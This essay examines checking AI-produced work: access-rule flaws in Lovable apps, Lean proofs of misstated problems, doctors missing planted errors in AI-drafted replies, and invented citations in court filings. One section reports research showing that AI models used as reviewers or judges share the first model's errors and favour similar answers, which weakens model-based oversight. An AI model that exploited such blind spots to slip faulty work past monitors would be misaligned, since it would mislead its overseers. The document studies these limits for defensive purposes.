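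In February 2026 Taimur Khan examined an education app that Lovable featured on its own site. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* quotes his summary of the main bug, "if you're a logged-in user, deny access". Visitors who had not logged in could read everyone's data, delete accounts and send bulk emails. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Both articles describe the scan of 170 applications as a separate finding.

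*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a scan of 1,645 applications in Lovable's showcase for inadequate row-level security, the database rules that determine which records each user may read or change. Applications built with Lovable typically let the user's browser query the database directly, so without these rules anyone can alter the query and ask for the whole table. Palmer and a colleague wrote a script that visited each application's homepage, recorded the requests the page sent, and changed them to ask for all the data. The rules were inadequate in 170 applications (10.3%).

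Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* reported the findings and noted that Palmer worked for Replit, a Lovable competitor. Lovable disputes the official vulnerability record because customers accept responsibility for protecting their applications' data, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database. The dispute is about who should have fixed the flaw, and the test is simple enough for either side to repeat. The script checked only homepages and never logged in, so it probably missed some vulnerable applications.

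In April 2025 Lovable added a security scanner. According to Palmer, it checked only whether an application had any row-level rule, not whether the rule was correct. The following month Palmer returned to Linkable, the site where the problem was first found. Its rules now seemed to work for logged-in users. But when Palmer removed the part of the request that identifies the user, the database returned everything. It also accepted a new record that Palmer had marked as "paid", though no payment had been made.

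Three short tests distinguish these faults. The table works out their results from the published descriptions, with the wrong ones in bold.

| Test | Correct result | Inverted check | No row-level rules | Linkable in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logged-in user requests their own record | Allow | **Refuse** | Allow | Allow |
| A logged-in user requests someone else's record | Refuse | Refuse | **Allow** | Refuse |
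| A visitor who has not logged in requests a record | Refuse | **Allow** | **Allow** | **Allow** |

The first test would have caught the inverted check, because the function blocked the people it was meant to admit, but it would have missed the other two faults. People who build an application tend to test what it should do, and an application with no access rules can pass all of those tests. Only the third test would have caught all three faults. It takes a few lines of code, and the person writing it only needs to know that strangers should not see the records.

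### Why a second model is a weaker check than it looks

Lovable's customers could not review the code themselves. An obvious remedy is to have another AI model review it. FrontierCode uses models to judge readability and style, although Lu and colleagues prefer ordinary tests for anything a program can check conclusively. How much a second model adds depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

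Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models made the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing a reviewing model from another company therefore helps less than it seems to, especially if both models are among the best available.

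*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined models as judges and measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for how good those models were.

Models also tend to prefer their own answers, sometimes with good reason, since a strong model's answer may be the better one. To separate justified from unjustified preference, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual and programming questions with verifiable answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own work was justified. When their own answer was wrong, however, stronger models were more inclined to favour it than weaker models were. Having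 the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, and the overlap may be smaller when a model is told to look for faults in a long patch. A second model can still find errors, just as the second inspector of simulated mammograms did. But treating its approval as independent leads to the same overestimate as multiplying the miss rates of the shop's two checks. Sending a request to Lovable's database without logging in gives a different kind of evidence, because the response does not depend on how convincing the code looks.

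### What a proof checker settles

Tests cover only the inputs someone chose, a weakness that formal proof removes. In a proof checker such as Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a precise language. A small core program then verifies that each step follows from the ones before it. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement holds in every case it covers. The reader still has to confirm that the proof contains no placeholder or extra assumption, and Lean can list everything the proof assumes.

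Even when a proof is valid, the statement it proves may not express what people meant. For example, a shop might mean to accept returns through day 30, while a programmer proves that its function accepts a return exactly when fewer than 30 days have passed. The proof checker Lean would accept the proof, and the shop would still turn away a customer on day 30.

Problem 124 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's open questions is a well-documented case of this in mathematics. The problem starts with some whole numbers of at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7, and a list of all their powers. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different entries in the list, provided that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each starting number d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

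In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of an Erdős problem to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof, and Lean accepted it. The proof was surprisingly easy for a question that had been open for decades, because this version counts 1 as a power of every starting number d (d⁰ = 1). Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed a harder question in 1996, in which the powers may start at a higher exponent. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős posed the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them.

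A short argument shows the difference the 1s make. Brown's criterion, a known result, guarantees that every positive whole number is a sum of different entries if the list, in increasing order, starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1. If x is the next entry, then for each starting number d, the powers already used are 1, d, d² and so on, up to just before some unused power dᵐ. Their sum is (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1). Since x is the smallest unused entry, dᵐ is at least x, so this sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding up over all the starting numbers gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier entries, as the criterion requires.

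Without the 1s, the sum for each starting number is smaller by 1, and the argument fails. With 3, 4 and 7, the smallest entry is then 3, so 1 and 2 cannot be formed, and neither can 5 and 6. The hard question is whether such gaps eventually stop. Lean had correctly verified the answer to the easier question, but it could not detect that mathematicians cared about the harder one.

Mismatches between a formal statement and its intended meaning are not rare. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the Lean and plain-language versions of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems that researchers often use to test AI systems. The two versions differed for more than half of the problems.

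On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, then withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers, roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People have to check the arguments in the other 400 or so by reading them.

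The sign error alone does not show whether the three withdrawn papers had passed a machine check, which affects what the withdrawal means. If a paper had no checked code, the wrong sign could be in any line of the argument, and a proof checker might well have caught it. If Lean had verified a complete proof, the error would have to be in the formal statement, in a definition the statement uses, or in the written paper's description of what the code proves. A person would have to look for it by comparing the code with the written paper.

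### Independent tests, reviewed specifications and real requests

The most useful change for ordinary software is to have someone write the tests from the requirement, without looking at the code. A person who reads "within 30 days" has a good chance of testing day 30 and expecting it to be accepted. A second model is less independent than a person, for the reasons above, but using one is still better than letting the first model derive the tests from its own function.

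When an agent writes its own tests, Lu and colleagues run them against the original code and require them to fail. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did, but not tests based on the same misunderstanding as the code. For example, a test that mistakenly expects a refusal on day 30 would meet this requirement, because it also fails when the function does not exist yet.

People also need to review the specification, whether it is a set of tests, a task description or a Lean statement, but careful reading is not enough. SWE-bench Verified came from such a review, in which three experts independently examined each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. The later audit still found flaws in 82 of those, when OpenAI looked closely at problems that a capable model kept failing.

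Lu and colleagues look for such flaws before they use a task. Each FrontierCode task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a deliberately wrong solution through the checks. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the official one, to make sure the checks accept it. Cognition reports that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. This is the company's own measurement, and it does not separate the effect of these two exercises from the rest of the process. The whole procedure takes more than 40 hours per task, so few software teams could copy it, but trying one wrong solution and one unusual correct one takes much less time.

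Before relying on a formal proof, a mathematician can check that the statement gives the right answer in a few known cases and that its assumptions don't contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. An unexpectedly short proof of an old problem is a good reason to read the statement again.

Some faults appear only when the software is running. The missing rules in Palmer's scan were database settings, so tests that use a simulated database would have passed. The three access tests therefore have to run against the application as its users will reach it. They also have to run again after each release because settings can change, as they did when Linkable moved its data to a new address and changed its rules between Palmer's two visits. It is safest to run the tests on a full copy of the application with invented users, because they can alter live data. Palmer's test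 of whether strangers could write to the database left a false "paid" record on a live site.

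## Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies and diagnostic advice

There is no test suite for replies to patients, so the doctor who sends an AI-drafted reply is usually the one who checks it. Patients write to their doctors through portals, secure websites linked to their medical records. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A model drafts an answer from the message and information in the record, and the doctor can send it, edit it or write a new one. Unlike Lovable's customers, these reviewers have the expertise to do the work themselves.

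### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025, npj Digital Medicine) ran a simulation with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor handled 18 patient messages that came with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. One draft had a typo in a medicine's name, one gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination guidance, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

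In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed two-thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited each one but left the error in. A clinic that treated every edited draft as checked would count those replies as safe.

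Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening condition in which a body short of insulin breaks down fat so fast that the blood turns acidic. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it can resemble a stomach virus. The child in the simulation had textbook signs of it, but only five doctors noticed the problem with the draft. The draft's generic advice about stomach viruses would have suited a child with one, so checking it sentence by sentence might have turned up nothing false. To catch the error, a doctor had to return to the original message, work out a diagnosis from the symptoms and compare it with the draft.

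In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance, 80% said it reduced their cognitive workload and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 doctors had sent at least one faulty reply, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent one.

All the doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation doesn't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

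### Wrong advice for doctors trained to question it

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional references. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

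In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the loss was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages cover all six cases, though the flawed set had errors in only three. If it did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors averaged about 28 points.

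The trial had no comparison group without access to AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals that did compare bad advice with none. Wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

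### How drafting becomes proofreading

A doctor who writes a reply from scratch must first decide what is wrong with the patient. An AI draft already contains that decision, so the doctor's job becomes finding faults in the text, which a doctor can do without forming an opinion about the patient. Even the proofreading went badly in the simulation, where most doctors overlooked a typo in the name of a medicine.

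Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI suggestion before forming their own judgment were more likely to defer to it. The researchers had expected experienced clinicians to be less prone to this than the public.

Checking also takes more effort than sending. The medication list, laboratory results and notes from the last visit are usually on other screens, while the send button is right next to the draft. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI's output as it becomes harder to verify. The work is also greatest where a mistake could do the most harm. In *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, Xi (2026) reports a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which doctors' edits about clinical interpretation took the most time per message. Scheduling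 edits took more time in total only because they were so frequent.

Fluent prose may make matters worse by conveying more confidence than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Screen layout may also have contributed to the doctors' misses, but this is an inference from related work, because neither Biro's simulation nor Qazi's trial compared layouts.

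Doctors do catch many factual errors in the notes that AI drafts from recorded consultations. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often correct names, medication doses and details of tests. This is probably because the doctor was in the room and remembers what was said, whereas a portal message may come from someone the doctor last saw a year ago.

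### Benefit and harm in the same studies

Newer studies mostly find that AI advice makes doctors more accurate overall, even though they follow some of its mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI tool's answer with the passages it cited and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group reconsidered its answers without the tool, so some of the gain may come from thinking again.

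In 171 decisions, the doctor was initially wrong and the tool was right, and doctors switched to the right answer 64% of the time. In another 48, the doctor was initially right and the tool was wrong, and doctors abandoned the right answer 35% of the time. The tool helped overall because the first situation was more than three times as common as the second. At the same switching rates, the benefit would disappear if the second situation were about 1.8 times as common as the first. The effect of AI advice on accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many AI errors a study includes and how accurate its doctors are without help.

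*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* also found mixed effects: among 185 medical students, using AI improved the accuracy of 65 and worsened that of 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a high rating did not indicate whether the AI had helped or harmed a student's accuracy.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. A Spanish simulation that also measured how doctors err on their own came closest to a null result on harm.

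### Do the simulations exaggerate the danger?

Doctors who work without AI also make mistakes, some of them the same. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors conduct 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time when they saw the suggestions and 62.3% of the time when they did not.

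When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestion visible and 38.8% with it hidden. The 17-point gap might be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the cases were deliberately difficult. But since the diagnoses often matched even when the suggestion was hidden, a good part of what looks like deference is probably the same symptoms misleading both doctor and assistant. Some of the doctors in Biro's simulation might likewise have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus without any draft. The misspelled medicine is harder to explain this way, since a doctor writing from scratch would have had to make the same typo.

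Planted errors may also be more common than real ones. Biro's doctors met them in 4 of 18 drafts (22%), and Qazi's in half of the cases. Published error rates for AI-written medical text vary too widely to show what rate is realistic. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite rates of unsupported content from 1–2% in controlled note-writing to 42% of summaries containing at least one unsupported statement. Half is surely too high for a deployed tool, but 22% may not be. Chanda's study avoids the problem because its errors were the model's own and affected roughly one question in eight.

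A lower error rate would mean fewer harmful replies, but it wouldn't necessarily make doctors more careful. If 1% of drafts contained a serious error and doctors missed two-thirds of those errors, as they did in the simulation, they would send about 7 harmful replies per 1,000 drafts used. The true number could be higher, because rare errors are easier to miss. Biro and colleagues suspect something similar happened even with errors in 22% of drafts, because most drafts were fine and may have made the doctors less alert.

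The participants also knew that no patient would be harmed, so they may have been less careful than at work. On the other hand, a working doctor has interruptions and a full inbox, and the radiologists in a study by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. This is reassuring compared with the simulation, where 35% to 45% sent faulty drafts untouched. But some doctors in the simulation edited a draft and still left its error in place, and the pilots mostly measured how much text changed.

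Thorough checking uses up some of the time that drafts are supposed to save. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes a dilemma in which rewriting a draft heavily adds to doctors' workload, but not doing so may let poor advice reach the patient. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) reports that drafts at one health system were associated with quicker replies but no reduction in clinicians' after-hours work.

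### Citations, warning lights and highlighted omissions

Showing the source of each claim puts the evidence on the same screen as the advice, so it seems an obvious remedy. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors in their study to judge whether each cited passage supported the tool's answer. The table compares decisions where doctors thought at least one passage supported the answer with those where they thought none did.

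| | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, tool right: doctor adopts the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, tool wrong: doctor keeps the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Doctors were very good at resisting wrong advice when no citation seemed to support it. When a citation did seem to support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, even though they had committed to that answer before seeing the tool's. A cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the claim is true. The numbers are small, and because the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. Explanations can also fail to protect doctors from wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased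 AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Warning doctors about the particular case worked better. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained doctors. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

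The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so either could be responsible for the gain. It may also overstate the traffic light's benefit, because researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and other models are more likely to detect inserted errors than mistakes they would make themselves. If ChatGPT had made the errors on its own, more of the wrong recommendations would probably have received a green light.

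Bedi and colleagues built a tool, CARE, that shows doctors where to check an AI-written medical summary. It highlights sentences in the summary that the source doesn't support, and sentences in the source that the summary should have included. A language model rates each sentence five times, and the tool highlights those whose average score crosses a threshold set using examples with known errors. In the main tests, the target was for the tool to miss an unsupported sentence in no more than 15% of summaries.

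In a trial of 75 reviews, the share of omissions detected rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the highlights, and reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The result is preliminary because the trial included only three clinicians, all of whom co-wrote the paper.

Doctors have to read much more to check the highlights for omissions than the highlights for unsupported statements. CARE marked 8% to 24% of summary sentences as possibly unsupported, which a doctor can manage. To find omissions in hospital discharge summaries, it marked about 236 of 359 source sentences, and a summary is of little use to a doctor who also has to read two-thirds of the original record.

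*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that ranks possible omissions from hospital summaries so that the doctor can stop after the first few. Two clinicians judged its top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the 250 candidates as clinically meaningful, but both confirmed only 28.4%. Counting only those that both confirmed, a doctor would find about three meaningful omissions in every ten suggestions.

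These highlighting tools work on summaries of records, but a reply to a patient also has to answer the patient's message. For the child with ketoacidosis, marking unsupported claims in the draft would probably have helped little, because the advice about stomach viruses was sound in itself. Highlighting the symptoms in the incoming message that a stomach virus doesn't explain would have been more useful.

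## Invented citations in court filings and judges' orders

Checking whether a cited case exists is easier than properly checking a doctor's AI-drafted reply, which requires working out what is wrong with the patient. A lawyer can look the case up in a minute or two and get a definite answer. Yet courts keep finding invented cases in briefs, and in July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders of their own because of AI errors that had bypassed their chambers' usual checks.

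*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. As Damien Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, the claimant's lawyers had limited access to a legal research service and used ChatGPT instead. They filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the invented cases instead of correcting the record. A search of any independent court database would have shown that the cases were missing.

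### What 2,334 recorded cases can show

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because there was little data on how common such errors were. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed.

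Most of the people in the database are not lawyers, and many entries record only a warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in a copy from 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587, and 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. The classification seems mostly sound. Stanford CIS (2025) reviewed 117 entries for US lawyers and excluded only three, two because the person was not a lawyer and one because it was a duplicate.

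The database is much weaker evidence of how often AI errors reach a court. It leaves out every invented citation that neither the judge nor the other side noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 US entries with roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher. The 40 million cases also include those in which no one used AI, so this is not an error rate for AI-assisted work. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally.

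Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". In July 2025 he had told NPR that he suspected there were many more than he had found (MPR News, 2025). Both may be true, since even several times the recorded number would be a tiny share of all filings.

### Two federal orders withdrawn in July 2025

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals's court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate's court in Mississippi issued a temporary order blocking a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Both judges withdrew the documents on 23 July. In October they answered questions from Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, in letters that the courts' administrative office forwarded. The table combines their answers with the errors listed by Grassley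 and the lawyers in the cases.

| | CorMedix opinion (Neals) | Mississippi order (Wingate) |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern, for legal research | A law clerk, as a drafting aid to summarise public documents in the case |
| Tool | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
| Errors | Quotations missing from the cited decisions, three decisions with the wrong outcome, two statements wrongly attributed to the defendants | People who were not parties, a misquoted law, unsupported facts, declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case |
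| Review skipped | Several levels, including citation-checking tools | Several levels, including citation-checking tools |
| Who noticed | The defendants' lawyers | Lawyers for both sides |
| Time until withdrawal | 23 days | 3 days |
| What the judge changed | A written ban on generative AI in research and drafting, and a stricter multi-level review | Review by a second law clerk before the judge receives a draft, and printed copies of all cited cases attached to the final draft |

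Both chambers already had a review process, but Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) each wrote that someone had posted an early draft to the docket, the court's official record of the case, before that review. The failure was at the handoff from approval to action. Neither judge explained who posted the draft, why nothing stopped it, or whether he had read it before it went out in his name. Adding a second reviewer wouldn't fix this by itself, because a draft could still be posted before either reviewer had read it. A more direct remedy would be an execution gate, here a docketing system that blocks an order until a named person has recorded that the review is complete.

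Wingate's printouts might serve some of the same purpose, because a draft without them would look unfinished to the person posting it. They would have done less to expose the errors in his own order. The main inaccuracies that Grassley (2025) listed in his letter to Wingate concerned the parties, the wording of the law and the evidence. A reviewer can't check those against earlier cases and would also need the list of parties, the text of the law and the declarations. The printouts would have helped more with the CorMedix errors. The opinion said that motions to dismiss had been denied in three decisions where the courts had granted them, as the defence pointed out in a letter published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), and anyone who opened those decisions could have seen the mistake.

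Neals had already banned generative AI in his chambers, but only verbally. The intern used it anyway and told no one, so a reviewer would have faced what Wang and colleagues call unclear provenance. A written ban is harder to misunderstand, but a reviewer still can't tell from a draft whether its writer obeyed it. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors objected that courts would gain more by embracing the technology. Checking every citation is useful whichever side is right, because it doesn't depend on knowing who or what wrote the sentence.

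ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that lawyers in another securities case cited the CorMedix opinion as supporting authority before Neals withdrew it. After the other side pointed out some of the mistakes, the lawyers said they would withdraw their notice. Once a court issues an opinion, later filings can cite it as a real source for its invented quotations. The lawyers' citation was genuine, so looking it up would have confirmed it.

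Both judges removed the flawed versions from public view and wrote that they did not want anyone to rely on them. The Clarke County Tribune reports that Wingate also backdated the replacement as if it were the original. He had first dismissed the mistakes as "clerical" and declined to explain them. Grassley (2025) complained that Neals's replacement opinion never mentioned the earlier one, but Neals pointed to a footnote that did.

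These accounts come from the judges responsible, so the details should be treated with some caution. Blaming an accidentally filed draft can be truthful but incomplete. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a government lawyer who blamed a mistakenly filed draft for invented quotations without mentioning that they came from an AI tool. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Neals and Wingate, by contrast, disclosed the AI use when Grassley asked.

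### A brief with many signatures and no check

In a law firm, a brief may pass through several people who could each look up the cases. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at another, who put the material in their brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research, according to an order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). ABA Journal reports that the court official who handled the matter penalised the two firms jointly but not the individual lawyers, calling the episode "a collective debacle".

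*Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case in Kansas, shows more clearly how responsibility for checking gets lost when several lawyers sign a brief. In *Lexos Media IP LLC v Overstock.com Inc. Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), the lawyer who drafted the brief recounts adding AI-generated citations and quotations to a first draft and circulating it, intending to check them later but never doing so. Two of the other lawyers who signed did not read the documents, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. The local lawyer in Kansas read them but did not look up the cases, although he had already found a wrong citation in one of the team's earlier briefs.

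The drafter knew that the citations were unchecked, but the draft looked ordinary, so a colleague reading it could not tell. Highlighting each citation until someone had opened the case would have shown readers which ones were still unchecked. Highlighting would not have helped with the two lawyers who never read the draft.

Senior lawyers can also miss invented citations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), a senior New York lawyer did not read the cases cited in a memorandum by a new lawyer who had used AI. She had her local co-counsel sign and file it, and he did not check it either. The court faulted both her and the co-counsel, and remarked that she had not explained why she fired the new lawyer instead of treating the mistake as a lesson.

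Extra signatures add protection only if the signers check separately. If each of four lawyers leaves the checking to the other three, they catch nothing. Cymek and colleagues suspected a mild form of this in people who inspected circuit boards after a robot. In these briefs, some of the lawyers did not check the citations at all.

Assigning someone to check citations isn't always enough. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger used an AI tool to help draft and condense a brief. According to Brinsa, he gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training on AI ethics. In his first letter to the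 court, he blamed the paralegal's review. The judge replied that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry (Will, 2026). She later ordered him to pay $2,500 and spared the firm because of its policy and training.

Invented citations also appear outside the courts. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report on welfare compliance that it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for A$440,000. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal judge. Neither Deloitte's review nor the department's caught these errors before publication. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI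 model, and agreed to refund part of the fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

Mistakes are easier to catch in a lawsuit because the opposing side has its own reasons to look for them. Opposing lawyers found the errors in the CorMedix opinion and in the *Leiske* brief. A consultant's report has no opposing side, and Deloitte's errors surfaced because a reader happened to know the supposed author. Even in a lawsuit, though, the opponent sees a brief only after it is filed and an order only after it takes effect, and an opponent without a lawyer may lack the skill to check either.

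### Which errors a lookup catches

Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs a free tool that finds the case a citation refers to. Its service for software developers checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Some flagged citations may be real, since any database can be missing cases. But a person only has to follow up the flagged ones, so the check is quick even for a long brief.

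A lookup confirms only that a case exists. Searching the opinion for the quoted words is nearly as mechanical and exposes invented quotations. Someone has to read the opinion to judge whether it supports the argument. The table applies these checks to the errors described above and also covers citations to a case that a later court has overturned.

| Error | Look up the case | Search it for the quoted words | Read it |
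|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case (*Mata*) | Caught | Caught, as there is nothing to search | Caught, as there is nothing to read |
| Invented quotation from a real case (CorMedix) | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Real case with the wrong outcome (CorMedix) | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Real case cited for something it does not say (*Leiske*) | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Real case that a later court overturned | Missed | Missed | Missed |

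Catching the last error requires a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. Commercial citators have existed for decades, and Free Law Project is building a free one.

In *Leiske*, the lawyer's correction made the remaining errors harder to find. One day after the defendants reported that his brief contained invented quotations, he filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions, so there was no quoted wording left to check with a text search. The new version still cited *Perconti* for the principle that people who manage an organisation almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle.

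Subtle errors may be replacing the obvious ones. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks also cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points needlessly. Detecting a needless concession requires a lawyer who knows the client's case.

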